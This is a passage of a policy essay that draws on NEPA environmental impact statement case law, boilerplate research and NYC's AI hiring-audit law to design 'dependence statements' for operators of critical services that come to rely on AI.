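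Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, describes the EIS as an accidental "penalty default", a standard outcome so unwelcome that people change their behaviour to escape it. Suppose a highway agency can either fill a wetland and spend years on an EIS, or move the road and finish its review in months. It may move the road even if none of its managers cares about the wetland. Its decision would then depend on the time and expense of the study, not on the information in it. A reform that makes the EIS quicker and cheaper therefore also weakens the incentive to avoid the harm.

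But the agency gets its reward when it promises mitigation. As Karkkainen points out, NEPA does not require follow-up monitoring, so nobody can be sure that the harm stays below the threshold. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) reports that agencies do not always carry out their mitigation plans, and that even when they do, the public may never learn whether the measures worked. The short route can also mean weaker analysis, fewer alternatives and little or no public involvement.

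Some lawmakers and agencies have adopted stronger mitigation requirements. The Army's regulations, which the Council quoted in its review, made promised mitigation an item in the project's budget and required the Army to reconsider the project if the money never came. *Let's Bring a Bit of Substance to NEPA* notes that California's environmental law requires public agencies to mitigate or avoid significant harm wherever feasible, whereas NEPA encourages mitigation only in a "somewhat backhanded way".

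### Outsiders using the facts

Once an agency publishes a draft, people outside it can find errors, propose alternatives and embarrass the agency. Whenever the agencies in Stava and colleagues' sample changed their mitigation plans or chose a new preferred alternative, they credited public comments. This is imperfect evidence, since an agency may credit the public even when it changed its mind for other reasons. But Ruple and Capone found that most of the reduction in harm from oil and gas projects came between the draft and the final EIS, when agencies receive and answer comments, which fits the same explanation. The reductions were also larger where the EIS considered more alternatives.

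Outsiders need some way to make the agency listen. In Denmark, the public has a strong influence because of a powerful complaints system, according to *Theorising EIA effectiveness* (2015). In Brazil, public prosecutors often take licensing cases to court. Hochstetler reports that Ibama reacted by publishing as much information as possible, as early as possible, hoping to hear objections before they became formal complaints.

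Public participation alone can achieve little. The hearings on Belo Monte, a hydroelectric dam in the Amazon, lasted 30 hours and drew 4,417 participants, who asked 682 questions. The finished dam still heavily affected indigenous people and other forest communities. Another researcher studied six more routine Brazilian projects and found that officials and developers spent most of the consultations presenting their plans, with little sign that residents' comments changed them.

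American agencies have recently loosened this part of the process, so the studies in this section describe an older and stricter system. Harvard EELP's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025) lists the Army Corps and the Navy among the bodies that rescinded their own NEPA rules in 2025. CATF, an environmental group that opposes the change, reports in *Rolling back NEPA puts clean energy progress and public trust at risk* (2025) that new procedures at the departments of Energy, the Interior and Agriculture make it optional to publish a draft for comment. If Ruple and Capone are right about when improvements happen, agencies that skip the draft will lose much of the benefit.

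### The sceptics and the defenders

Sceptics argue that the statement comes too late. Participants in the Council on Environmental Quality's review said that agencies and companies usually start planning long before the NEPA process begins, and have ruled out the real alternatives by then. A study done that late can examine a chosen site "in microscopic detail" without anyone asking whether to build there. Courts have tried to set a point by which agencies must begin the process, with mixed results.

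A Connecticut expressway in the same review suggests that stopping a project takes a law that lets an official reject it. In 1973 the state began a 12-year NEPA process, and at the end it preferred to build a new 12-mile road. In 1987 it asked the Army Corps for a permit to fill 77 acres of wetland. The Corps refused two years later, partly because the state could have widened the existing highway instead. The wetlands law gave the Corps the power to refuse, which NEPA does not. The years of study may have helped the Corps identify the alternative, but they had not persuaded Connecticut to choose it.

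The more radical objection is that politics determines the decision and the study makes it look justified. *Explaining the political nature of Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA)*, by Bond, Pope and colleagues, argues that decades of research have not convincingly shown that EIA makes decisions more accountable by providing objective evidence. On this view, governments keep EIA because its goals are vague enough for powerful groups to get what they want and still call the process effective. CCSI's *Tackling the EIA Impact Gap* similarly finds "the appearance of action" on social and environmental protection in oil, gas and mining, but little meaningful progress.

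Bond and colleagues explain even improvements in EIA as concessions that help to keep the political system in place. Their theory is difficult to disprove because both good and bad results would fit it. It is also hard to reconcile with politicians' and developers' efforts to weaken assessment. Brazilian legislators proposed at least fifteen versions of new licensing laws between 2004 and 2015, and the ones that advanced furthest would have made licensing faster and less intrusive. These efforts suggest that assessment is more than a formality, although Brazil's licences are stronger than a duty to study.

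Defenders of NEPA can point to James Watkins, the energy secretary, who told a House committee in 1992, "thank God for NEPA". He had been under pressure to choose a technology for producing tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons, and he put off the choice. Under a later secretary, Hazel O'Leary, the department used a NEPA review to rethink its plan for dealing with hydrogen building up in radioactive waste tanks, and the modified plan saved about $435 million. Both examples come from the Council, which was looking for successes as well as failures. In the tritium case, NEPA seems to have helped an official who already had doubts, and it might not have influenced an official without them.

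Defenders add that statements have slow effects that a study of single decisions would miss. In the Dutch research, based on more than 600 telephone interviews about 100 projects, 65% of assessments had some indirect effect, such as improving an organisation's abilities or changing its values. Cashmore and colleagues hypothesise that EIA does more good through such effects than people usually assume. On present evidence, the sceptics are right about whether projects go ahead, and the defenders have a good case about how developers build them.

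### What would carry over to a private operator?

Information alone could change more decisions about AI than it has under NEPA, because a private operator studying its own dependence learns about a danger to itself as well as to others. A federal agency studying a dam learns mostly about harm to other people and to wildlife, which it may not care about. A hospital's board would want to know that its remaining coordinators could not run the emergency queue without the AI, much as the Pentagon's leaders wanted other suppliers once they saw that they had only one. Information would do less to prevent harm to patients, and the hospital would need outside pressure to address that, as agencies did.

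The changes that environmental statements prompt before filing would probably carry over best to AI assessments. While the hospital is still planning, it can keep the old scheduling program by renewing a maintenance contract. Two years later, it might have to rebuild the program. The statement may be the first document that makes anyone ask about keeping the old program. But a manager who sees the statement as an obstacle could treat it as a checklist, as *Environmental assessment in The Netherlands* predicts reluctant developers will do.

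Lawmakers could also deliberately build in the incentive that NEPA created by accident. For example, an operator whose fallback capacity stays above one half might have to file only two pages, while an operator below that line would have to write a full statement and wait for a regulator to review it. Some operators would keep extra staff to stay above the line. A regulator could check fallback capacity more easily than a wildlife agency can count fish. It could look at the payroll and ask the coordinators to run the queue for a day without the AI. It would have to repeat the check, because managers would be tempted to cut the extra jobs once the short form was accepted. It would also have to watch for operators that split one large deployment into several small ones.

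In-house specialists would matter less for AI assessments than they do in federal agencies, which write environmental studies every year and so need permanent staff. A hospital group may install only a few important AI systems, and it could hire consultants, as developers usually do for EIA. The consultants' influence would end when they finished the report and left. A large bank or grid company would have enough work for permanent staff, but its specialists could easily end up writing the statements while managers with savings targets made the decisions, a division like the Forest Service's.

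Outside scrutiny would be the hardest part to reproduce. A grid operator has good reason not to publish exactly how badly it would cope without its AI, because an attacker could use the information. If a hospital's statement stays secret, patients' groups and journalists cannot challenge it, and a rival hospital cannot show that it managed to keep more staff. The regulator would have to scrutinise the statements itself, perhaps with help from insurers or staff unions who could read them in confidence. Someone must at least be assigned to read them. One of the proposals in Brazil, a constitutional amendment, would have required developers of priority projects to present an environmental study, but it did not provide for anyone to analyse the study or allow the project to be blocked afterwards. Federal prosecutors attacked the amendment as unconstitutional.

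## How early must the statement be made?

A regulator can do little with a dependence statement that arrives after the operator has signed the contracts and dismissed the staff. NEPA ties the environmental statement to a "proposal" for federal action, but Congress did not say when a plan becomes a proposal. Judges therefore had to work out how long officials remain free to change their minds. In two decisions ten years apart, the federal appeals court in Washington linked the point of commitment first to the money an agency had already spent, and then to a legal power the government had given up.

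### Money spent on a reactor

A fast breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it uses by turning a common form of uranium into plutonium. In 1971 President Nixon promised a successful demonstration by 1980. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency developing the technology, was soon spending more than $100 million a year on it. The commission predicted that by 2000 breeders would have as much capacity as all the power stations the country then had.

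The Commission accepted that it had to write an EIS for each large test plant but had not written one for the whole programme. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, which explained scientific issues to the public, sued. The trial judge remarked that nobody needed a statement at the stage of E = mc² and that the Commission would surely need one long before there were a thousand breeders, but found it hard to say "exactly where in this chain" the duty began. The judge decided that it had not begun yet, because the programme was still research.

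The appeals court reversed that decision. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Judge Wright (1973) first asked whether research counts as a federal action. Courts already required statements when an agency gave a private company permission to build something. Wright reasoned that developing the breeder had the same effect, since no utility could build one until the technology existed.

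Wright next argued that research spending is an investment, and that once a technology is ready to sell, the investment "acts to compel" its use. Suppose breeder reactors and solar power would each cost $2 billion to develop, and the government has already spent $1.5 billion on breeders. Finishing the breeder would now cost $500 million, compared with $2 billion for solar power, so officials may reasonably choose the breeder even if solar power would have been the better choice at the start.

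The Commission admitted that its spending had slowed work on other reactor designs. In January 1973 Oak Ridge National Laboratory was told to stop developing a rival molten-salt breeder. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009), in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, note that the people who would have had to approve its funding were already heavily committed to the main programme, although the rival design was also expected to breed less fuel.

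The court still had to decide when the statement must be made. Wright faced the Collingridge dilemma seven years before Collingridge described it. A statement written too early would contain guesswork, while one written too late would be accurate but of little help. The court asked four questions to find a date in between. How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon? How much does anyone know about its effects and about the alternatives? How far is the agency already committing resources and closing off options? How severe would the environmental effects be?

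For the breeder, every answer favoured writing the statement at once. The Commission objected that it would need a crystal ball, but it had already used a cost-benefit forecast running past 2000 to win money from Congress. Wright saw no reason why it could forecast the benefits that far ahead but not the radioactive waste. The court suggested that agencies running long research programmes check regularly, perhaps once a year, whether a statement was due, and give written reasons if they decided it was not.

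### What became of the breeder

The Commission issued a draft in March 1974 and a longer version, of 4,300 pages, the following January. The head of the agency that took over the programme concluded that the document "amply" demonstrated the need to continue, although problems with safety and waste remained unsolved. In 1977 President Carter tried to cancel the planned demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, but Congress kept paying for it. In the American Presidency Project's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, Carter complained that the government was "compelled to spend $15 million per month" on a project he considered unnecessary.

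President Reagan ordered the plant's completion in October 1981. Less than four weeks later, the government gave notice that it would update the programme's EIS. When the Department of Energy published the update, *Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program* (1982), the design was about 90% complete and the project had received or ordered about 60% of the hardware. The department found no significant environmental effects that it had missed in 1975. This was close to the late statement Wright had warned about, because the president had already decided to complete the plant and factories were making its parts.

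Congress ended the project in October 1983. Its estimated cost had risen from $699 million in 1972 to more than $4 billion, and the project had already spent about $1.7 billion. Cochran and colleagues attribute the end of the breeder programme mainly to fears about the spread of nuclear weapons and to a growing belief that breeders would not be competitive for decades, and do not credit the EIS.

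Wright was therefore only partly right about sunk money. It probably made the programme harder to leave, though it did not force anyone to use breeders, and the plant survived for six years after a president tried to cancel it. Wright also took the Commission's forecasts as proof that it could look ahead, but they were very poor. In 1974 the Commission projected about 2,000 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2008, and the actual figure was about 100. A statement early enough to influence a decision may have to rest on figures from the people who most want the project. Wright recognised this bias and thought the Commission should have to publish its figures for that reason, so that others could challenge them.

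### Signing away the power to refuse

The same appeals court used the four questions again in a case about coal mining across the northern Great Plains, where environmental groups wanted one statement for the whole region. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their use in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), holding that judges could not demand a statement before an agency had made a formal proposal. The government was considering individual mines and a national leasing programme but had no plan for the region, so no regional statement was due. Justice Marshall, dissenting in part, objected that judges would now have to wait until agencies had made up their minds, when an order to write a statement "invites *post hoc* rationalizations".

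Even a formal decision may not obviously commit anyone to anything. In the early 1980s the Forest Service and the Interior Department decided to issue oil and gas leases in two national forests in Idaho and Wyoming without writing an EIS. They reasoned that signing a lease disturbs no land and that few leases lead to drilling. If a company wanted to drill, the agencies would study that site then.

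In *Sierra Club v. Peterson*, Judge MacKinnon (1983) considered what the government could still do at that later date. On most of the land, the leases barred surface use unless the Forest Service approved it, and the Sierra Club accepted that the study for these leases could come later. On the other 28,000 acres, the government could impose "reasonable" conditions on drilling but could not forbid it, so a later study might lead to a better-placed road or well but not to a decision to have neither. The court held that the lease was the commitment for those acres, and that the EIS had to come before it.

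The court said the government could write the EIS before leasing. It could put off the study only if it kept the power to block all activity in the meantime and to refuse any plan whose effects were unacceptable. The same court, the D.C. Circuit (2021), was still applying this test almost four decades later. Commitments of this kind are easy to overlook. According to the National Academies, nobody had challenged an onshore federal oil and gas lease under NEPA until this case, more than ten years after the act took effect.

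### Dividing a project into small pieces

An agency can also escape review through *segmentation*, which means dividing a large project into parts that each look harmless. *Appropriate Scope of an Environmental Impact Statement*, a 1976 note in the Duke Law Journal, described the practice as seemingly "endemic" in highway building. In San Antonio, planners split an expressway into three sections, with the middle one crossing parkland. An appeals court rejected the split because building the two ends first would have left little choice but to join them through the park. Planners sometimes split projects without intending to evade the law. They received money for particular stretches of road and had to use it within two years, which encouraged them to think about one stretch at a time.

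The courts' usual test for highways was *independent utility*, meaning that a section must be useful even if nobody builds the rest. Judges have also considered whether one project exists to serve another. *Thomas v. Peterson*, a case summary from AASHTO, an association of state highway officials, concerns a logging road in a national forest. The Forest Service studied the road alone, found no significant impact, and then studied two timber sales that would use it. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, an appeals court required a single EIS for the road and the sales in 1985.

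The independent utility test can be easy to pass. The Duke note describes a Texas dam that was part of a much larger navigation and flood-control scheme. An appeals court allowed a separate statement for the dam because it also had local uses. The note suggests that if courts read the test this broadly, they would seldom find that an agency had divided a project improperly.

Most AI tools would pass too. Suppose the hospital group in the earlier example adds a second AI tool to plan discharges and a third to schedule operating theatres. Each is useful without the others. In each of its three statements, the group could truthfully name the same four coordinators as its fallback. But if all three tools used the same model and the supplier withdrew it, four people would have to do three jobs at once. A rule could prevent this by requiring one statement for all AI tools that share fallback staff.

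*Kleppe* is only of limited help in such cases. The Supreme Court accepted that an agency must consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time and have a combined effect on a region. An operator that adds one tool every six months never has two proposals pending. Each new statement would have to take account of the tools already in place, but by the third statement the operator may be unable to work without the first two tools.

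### One broad statement, followed by narrower ones

The Council on Environmental Quality's early answer to segmentation was for agencies to write one statement for a whole programme and then shorter ones for its parts. The Interior Department did this for coal, writing a national statement on its leasing programme in 1975 and separate statements on particular mines. A programme statement lets officials consider combined effects and basic alternatives once, before they choose any sites.

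An early statement can also be too general to be useful. Two courts rejected a programme statement on spraying herbicides in national forests because it did not discuss specific places. People who live near a future project may also not realise that a national document affects them, and so miss the chance to comment.

Little is known about how well these broad statements work. Mandelker (2010), in *The National Environmental Policy Act: A Review of Its Experience and Problems*, argues that reviewing agencies' plans is the most effective way to get a wider view of environmental effects, but finds that agencies, courts and Congress have greatly reduced the opportunity to do so. For example, Congress exempted state and regional transport plans, even though these shape which roads later receive federal money. The review is a legal assessment of the rules and does not measure whether programme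 statements led to better decisions.

Broad statements also go out of date. In an earlier study cited by Mandelker, Stark Ackerman pointed out that a fire, an insect outbreak or a change in the economy can undermine a long-term forest plan and the analysis behind it. He suggested replacing occasional large plans with smaller, more regular decisions. The problem would be worse for AI. A grid company could file one statement for its whole automation plan and add a page for each new tool, but the tools might change several times before the company finished the plan.

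### AI without a decision to review

AI often enters a service without a formal proposal. A team tries a tool for three months and never stops using it, or a supplier adds an AI feature to software that the operator bought years ago. Shelby notes that a supplier can also change the model underneath a product, so the operator may be relying on a different system without deciding to. According to a survey by British financial regulators that Shelby cites, about three quarters of financial firms were using AI by November 2024, and most uses involved some automated decision-making. A rule that covered only new deployments would miss much of the dependence that already exists.

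The reasoning in *Peterson* would also miss much AI dependence. An operator that can cancel its AI contract at a month's notice still has the legal power to refuse, so on that reasoning its statement could wait. But that power is of little use once the operator has no practical alternative. Wright's argument fits AI better because it is about choices that remain legal but become steadily less attractive. A dependence rule should therefore focus on the point at which the operator starts to lose its practical alternative.

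### A control room passes four triggers

Lawmakers could require the statement when the operator signs a contract, when AI makes more than a set share of decisions, when people stop doing the same work in parallel, or when the operator dismisses its fallback staff. Suppose an electricity company has 20 controllers who plan how to reroute power around faults. A routine software update adds an AI tool that suggests plans. Six months later the company signs a five-year contract for the full version. The controllers still draw up their own plan for every fault and compare it with the AI's, but by month 12 the company uses the AI's plan for more than half the faults. In month 18 the controllers stop making their own plans, and in month 24 the company dismisses 12 of them.

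| Trigger | Month | What the company could do without AI | How it could avoid the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the contract | 6 | Everything, and it has not yet committed any money | Keep using the free version, or call the project a pilot |
| AI makes half of the decisions | 12 | Everything, with controllers in daily practice | Count a plan as a human decision if a controller clicks "approve" |
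| Parallel human work ends | 18 | Everything, but controllers begin to lose practice | Have controllers copy the AI's plans and call them their own |
| Dismissal of fallback staff | 24 | At most about 40% of the work, since 8 of the 20 controllers remain | Leave jobs empty when people resign |

The contract is the only trigger that comes before the company commits money. But that is also when the company knows least about how the AI will perform, and there would have been no contract if the tool had stayed a free update. The share of decisions is the easiest trigger to evade, because the company chooses what counts as a decision and who is recorded as making it. Dismissals are the easiest to verify, but they come too late. By month 24 the remaining controllers have gone six months without practice, and managers have probably promised the savings to the board.

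The end of parallel work is the best of the four dates for the main statement, provided the company has to file before that work ends, perhaps in month 15. That date also does well on Wright's four questions. The company would have nine months of comparisons between the AI's plans and its controllers' plans, would clearly intend to rely on the AI, and would still have all 20 controllers. Paying people to duplicate the AI's work is expensive, but it lets the company learn more before giving up the alternative, a benefit economists call *quasi-option value*. A regulator could catch fake parallel work by giving the controllers some faults without showing them the AI's plan.

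Some operators would never run AI and human planning in parallel. For them, the statement would have to come before anyone acts on the AI's output without an independent human plan. A regulator could treat any large fall in the number of controllers as a second trigger, whether the company dismissed them or did not replace those who left.

None of these triggers would cover dependence that grows after the filing. At the Pentagon, for example, staff were still building new workflows in Claude after the order to remove it. The yearly check Wright suggested would suit this problem better than it suited reactors. Each year, the electricity company would have to list the AI tools its control room uses, including any added through updates, and either revise its statement or explain in writing why no revision was needed.

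## Why do statements turn into boilerplate?

An electricity company that had to review its dependence statement every year could copy last year's text and change the date. Federal agencies have faced the same temptation with environmental impact statements for more than fifty years. The list of irreversible and irretrievable commitments is the part of an impact statement most like a dependence statement, and an agency can fill it with a few sentences that would suit almost any project.

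### Two answers to one requirement

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Tier 1 Final Environmental Impact Statement* covers a plan for the Northeast Corridor, the railway between Washington and Boston. Its section on irreversible commitments is under 250 words long and contains no quantities. The agency wrote that construction would commit resources "through the use of fossil fuel, labor, and construction materials", which is true of most construction projects. The section covers only the preferred plan and refers readers to the draft for more detail, but the agency had left that discussion unchanged. Exact figures for every wetland would have been too much to expect from a broad programme statement, but the agency could have given a range.

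The Air Force did much better when choosing between three sites for a 12,000-acre training range in Idaho. *Irreversible and Irretrievable Commitment of Resources*, a chapter of about 1,000 words in its EIS, estimates how much shrub habitat the range would destroy at each site. It gives one figure for the expected loss and another for the unlikely case in which the whole range became useless as habitat.

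| Site | Expected loss (acres) | Loss if the whole range is lost as habitat (acres) |
|---|---|---|
| Clover Butte | 24 | 4,197 |
| Grasmere | 15 | 6,553 |
| Juniper Butte | 169 | 1,876 |

The sites rank in opposite orders in the two columns. An official who cared about the expected loss would avoid Juniper Butte, while one who feared the worst case would avoid Grasmere. According to the chapter, if the Air Force no longer needed the range, it would return the land to the Bureau of Land Management and restore it where appropriate. The Defense Department had returned more than 300,000 acres of an older range in 1963. The Air Force did not estimate how long the restoration would take or what it would cost.

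Even this chapter contains some filler, including a paragraph on steel and concrete that applies equally to all three sites. It also leaves open the hardest question, which is whether the loss of sacred places could be reversed. The Shoshone-Paiute Tribes had warned that the range would disturb these places, but the Air Force did not know exactly where they were, so it wrote only that the loss "may be irreversible or irretrievable".

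Two documents cannot show what is typical, but another agency's guidance helps explain how such different answers can both be acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration's *1050.1F Desk Reference* (2020) suggests that staff ask whether a project would use fuel, need building materials, or alter habitats or historic sites. Staff can answer each question with a yes or no, and the guidance does not call for quantities or the cost of undoing the project. It also lets staff skip the subject in an environmental assessment. Only about 1% of NEPA reviews result in an environmental impact statement, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025).

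The two agencies use the key words differently. The Aviation Administration follows the common usage, in which *irretrievable* means a temporary loss of use, and it treats the loss of cultural resources as *irreversible*. The Air Force gives the disturbance of a cultural site and the extinction of a species as examples of *irretrievable* losses. If a hospital were told to describe its "irreversible dependence" on AI without being given a definition, it could choose whichever meaning made its answer shortest.

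### The same words for different risks

Asking for numbers would help, but boilerplate can contain numbers too. *Recycled text and risk communication in natural gas pipeline environmental impact assessments* (Hileman, Angst and colleagues, 2021) examines how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission described landslide risk for 46 large gas pipelines it approved between 1997 and 2019. Half of the pipelines crossed no high-risk ground, while the Mountain Valley Pipeline, in Virginia and West Virginia, crossed about 225 miles of it.

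The researchers scored the similarity of each pair of texts from 0 to 1, giving more weight to words that few documents shared. They then used a statistical model to predict each pair's similarity from the pipelines' locations, their landslide risk and the number of sentences about landslides. About 7% of the pairs were more alike than the model predicted. Many of these came from pipelines that the Commission approved at around the same time, some with very different risks.

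The Commission introduced the landslide figures for Mountain Valley in almost the same sentences it had used for the Constitution Pipeline, changing only the place names, mileages and risk ratings, although Constitution was to cross no high-risk ground. Someone who read only the Mountain Valley statement would have learned that 152 miles of the route in West Virginia were highly prone to landslides, but not that this was extraordinary for a pipeline. During construction, a slope failure closed a public road, and a later landslide left a house unsafe to live in.

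The Commission also reused its promises, describing erosion control in the same words for a pipeline with no high-risk ground and for another with more than 80 miles of it. A landowner reading either document would probably have thought engineers had made that plan for that route. The Commission approved all 46 pipelines, which Hileman and colleagues see as a possible sign that its reviews are largely a formality, though they accept that companies may drop their worst projects before review.

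A much larger study is more reassuring. Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri (2022), in *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, searched for shared passages in 1,015 environmental impact statements that 22 agencies published between 2013 and 2020. They found that agencies mostly reused text where there was a clear reason to, or where two statements had the same authors or consulting firm. They concluded that agencies "largely do not engage in pro forma compliance efforts".

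The two studies are compatible. The Commission's pipelines are similar projects reviewed by a single agency, which makes copying easy, yet most pairs of texts were no more alike than expected. But a low rate of copying doesn't prove that a statement is informative. Someone at the Railroad Administration may have written its whole section from scratch, and it would still tell a reader very little. Assessments of AI in critical systems would also be written under conditions close to those in which Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri found the most reuse. Many hospitals, for example, would buy similar products from a few suppliers and hire the same few consultants to write about them.

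### Why staff reuse text

Some agencies require boilerplate. Caltrans' *Environmental Document Annotated Outline*, a template from California's transport department, prints "required boilerplate text" in red. Authors generally may not edit this text, but they may delete it where it does not apply. In its *Environmental Impact Statement (EIS)*, Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT) tells authors to insert "prepared statements". Much of this text presumably describes laws and procedures, where new wording would only introduce mistakes. Boilerplate becomes a problem when authors also use it to describe the project.

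For *Exploring National Environmental Policy Act Processes Across Federal Land Management Agencies*, Stern and Mortimer (2009) interviewed 25 people at the Forest Service, the National Park Service, the Bureau of Land Management and the Army Corps of Engineers. Most said they used some boilerplate, usually by editing an earlier environmental impact statement, and most thought they could not finish on time without it. Specialists were often too busy to write their own sections, so team leaders drafted them and asked the specialists to check them. Some leaders did not want their regional coordinators to find out.

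Many of the staff were not writing for the person making the decision. They were often confused when interviewers asked who the audience was. One answered that "we're writing EAs for the 9th Circuit", meaning the federal appeals court for the western states. Staff added material to protect the document in court, and most blamed judges for its length. Only one decision-maker reported having read an entire EIS, although the interviewers did not ask all of them. The sample is small and the interviews are old, but staff had little reason to invent these admissions.

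In several of the cases, officials knew what they would choose before anyone had finished the draft. An official who has already decided has little use for a specific statement, and a vague one is less risky for its authors because it gives opponents less to attack. Ulibarri, Marantz and Scott (2019) point out in an early version of *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents* that judges have repeatedly condemned boilerplate in these documents. But an agency that writes 200 empty words can at least point to them if it is accused of leaving out the list of irreversible commitments, which would plainly break the law.

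### Page limits and deadlines

Regulators tried to limit the length of statements long before Congress did. Under the Council on Environmental Quality's old regulations, in *Part 1502*, the main text of a final EIS was normally supposed to be under 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex proposal. Agencies mostly ignored this. The Council on Environmental Quality (2019) measured 568 statements and found that drafts had a median of 403 pages and an average of 586, without appendices. An Army Corps employee told Stern and Mortimer that the Corps exceeded the guideline in almost every document.

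The length of statements varies from year to year. According to the R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, the median peaked at 490 pages in 2016 and had fallen to about 312 by 2019.

In 2023 Congress wrote the limits of 150 and 300 pages into the act and gave agencies two years to complete an EIS. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports that agencies took a median of 2.2 years to complete the statements they issued in 2024, 28% less than in 2020. The new deadline cannot explain much of that drop, because at least half of those statements were under way before Congress acted. According to the White House, agencies met the two-year mark for only 39% of the statements they completed between 2021 and 2024.

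These limits address the cost of statements more than their lack of substance. Appendices do not count towards the 150 pages, so an agency can move padding into them. A short limit might force agencies to leave out what the decision-maker does not need, but they could just as easily cut the details and keep the standard paragraphs. A page limit would not remove the Railroad Administration's boilerplate section on irreversible commitments, for example, because the section is already short.

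### Mitigation that always works

Statement writers can also rate a serious problem as insignificant because the developer has promised to fix it. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 68 statements from seven jurisdictions, including Brazil, California, Queensland, and England and Wales. About a fifth of the statements rated each impact both before and after mitigation. In these, the writers rated 447 impacts with a proposed remedy as significant, but 425 of them as no longer significant once they counted the proposed remedies.

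Some of those remedies may well have worked, but the researchers found no statement that assessed both how effective its measures would be and how uncertain that effect was. Developers also hedged some of their promises with phrases such as "where feasible" and "to the extent possible".

The nine mining projects in the sample are the closest parallel to reversing an AI dependency. Mines can leak acid water for decades or centuries after they close, but most of the nine statements covered no more than four years after closure, and only one covered a period consistent with the scientific evidence. A company that assesses such a short period can truthfully report that it found no lasting harm. An operator filing a dependence statement could similarly understate the difficulty of reversal by assuming that it would rehire its old staff within a month, or by estimating fallback capacity for the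 first day of an outage rather than the thirtieth.

### New York's missing audits

New York City has run the best-documented test of a similar duty for AI. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year. The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants of different races and sexes, and the employer must publish the results and notify applicants. As with NEPA, the duty is procedural, so an employer may keep using a tool that does badly in the audit.

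*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or has nothing to report, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

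An employer with a bad result also had a reason not to publish it. The fine for not publishing is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, but a published audit showing bias could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination, which might cost far more. This may be why nearly all the published audits were favourable. In almost every one, the tool selected each group at more than 80% of the rate of the most successful group, a threshold commonly used as a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases.

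More audits have appeared since, but they are hard to use. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. These audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers overwrote the previous year's audit when they posted a new one. Many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated that including the missing applicants could often have pushed a tool below the 80% line.

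The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that city staff found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17. The city had particular trouble when an employer did not disclose that it used AI, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

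The city government has a similar problem with its own AI. A later state audit, described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), found that the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use. A spokesman pointed out that the city's latest annual list had a record number of entries, which is progress, but the list could still omit the tools that matter most.

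A dependence rule could fail in the same way if operators decided whether their AI was important enough to report. A regulator could prevent null compliance by requiring every operator of a critical system to file a statement, even if it is only one signed page saying that the service does not depend on AI. Failing to file would then be a violation, and a false statement would be evidence against the person who signed it.

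### Questionnaires for government AI

Before a Canadian federal department starts using an automated system to make or support decisions about people, it must complete a standard questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, including expert review and more human involvement in decisions. Standard questions make answers easier to compare than free text, and a department cannot avoid the consequences of a high score by describing the system in reassuring terms.

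But the department fills in the form itself and has a reason to aim for a lower level. It can also take 15% off its score by reporting enough mitigation measures. As with the impacts in Singh and colleagues' sample, these measures can change the rating before anyone has seen whether they work.

The United States has a looser version. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to write an impact assessment before using any "high-impact" AI, and gave them a year to make existing systems comply. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must judge this for themselves, much as employers do in New York. An official who wants to avoid the assessment can argue that the AI's output is only advice and that a person makes the decision.

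### When writing costs almost nothing

AI is likely to make boilerplate easier to produce and harder to recognise. *NEPATEC v2.0*, by Munikoti, Nally and colleagues, describes a large collection of NEPA documents that a team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compiled for the Department of Energy. The collection is in a standard format that software can search and analyse. A language model with access to old statements could draft a new one in minutes. It could also vary the wording each time, so a comparison like the one Hileman and colleagues made would find less copying even if the documents contained no more information.

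A long, detailed statement used to at least show that someone had spent time on it, but it is much weaker evidence of that now that AI models can write one quickly. This would particularly affect dependence statements, because part of their value is that they make managers find out whether anyone can still do the work. A hospital could ask an AI model to describe how the hospital would cope without AI, then file the fluent answer without speaking to any of its coordinators.

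Regulators could use the same tools to compare each new statement with every earlier one and pick out passages that would fit any hospital, or figures far from the usual range. With that comparison, someone reading the Mountain Valley statement could have seen at once how unusual its 225 miles were.

### What produces a specific answer

The evidence on what works is thin, consisting mainly of one good chapter and recommendations from people who have studied bad documents. The Air Force's answers were specific because it measured the loss in a physical unit, acres, for every site. It also considered a bad case as well as the expected one, and cited an occasion when the military had given land back. An operator could similarly report, for each option it is considering, how many patients or payments its staff could handle without AI on the first day and after a month.

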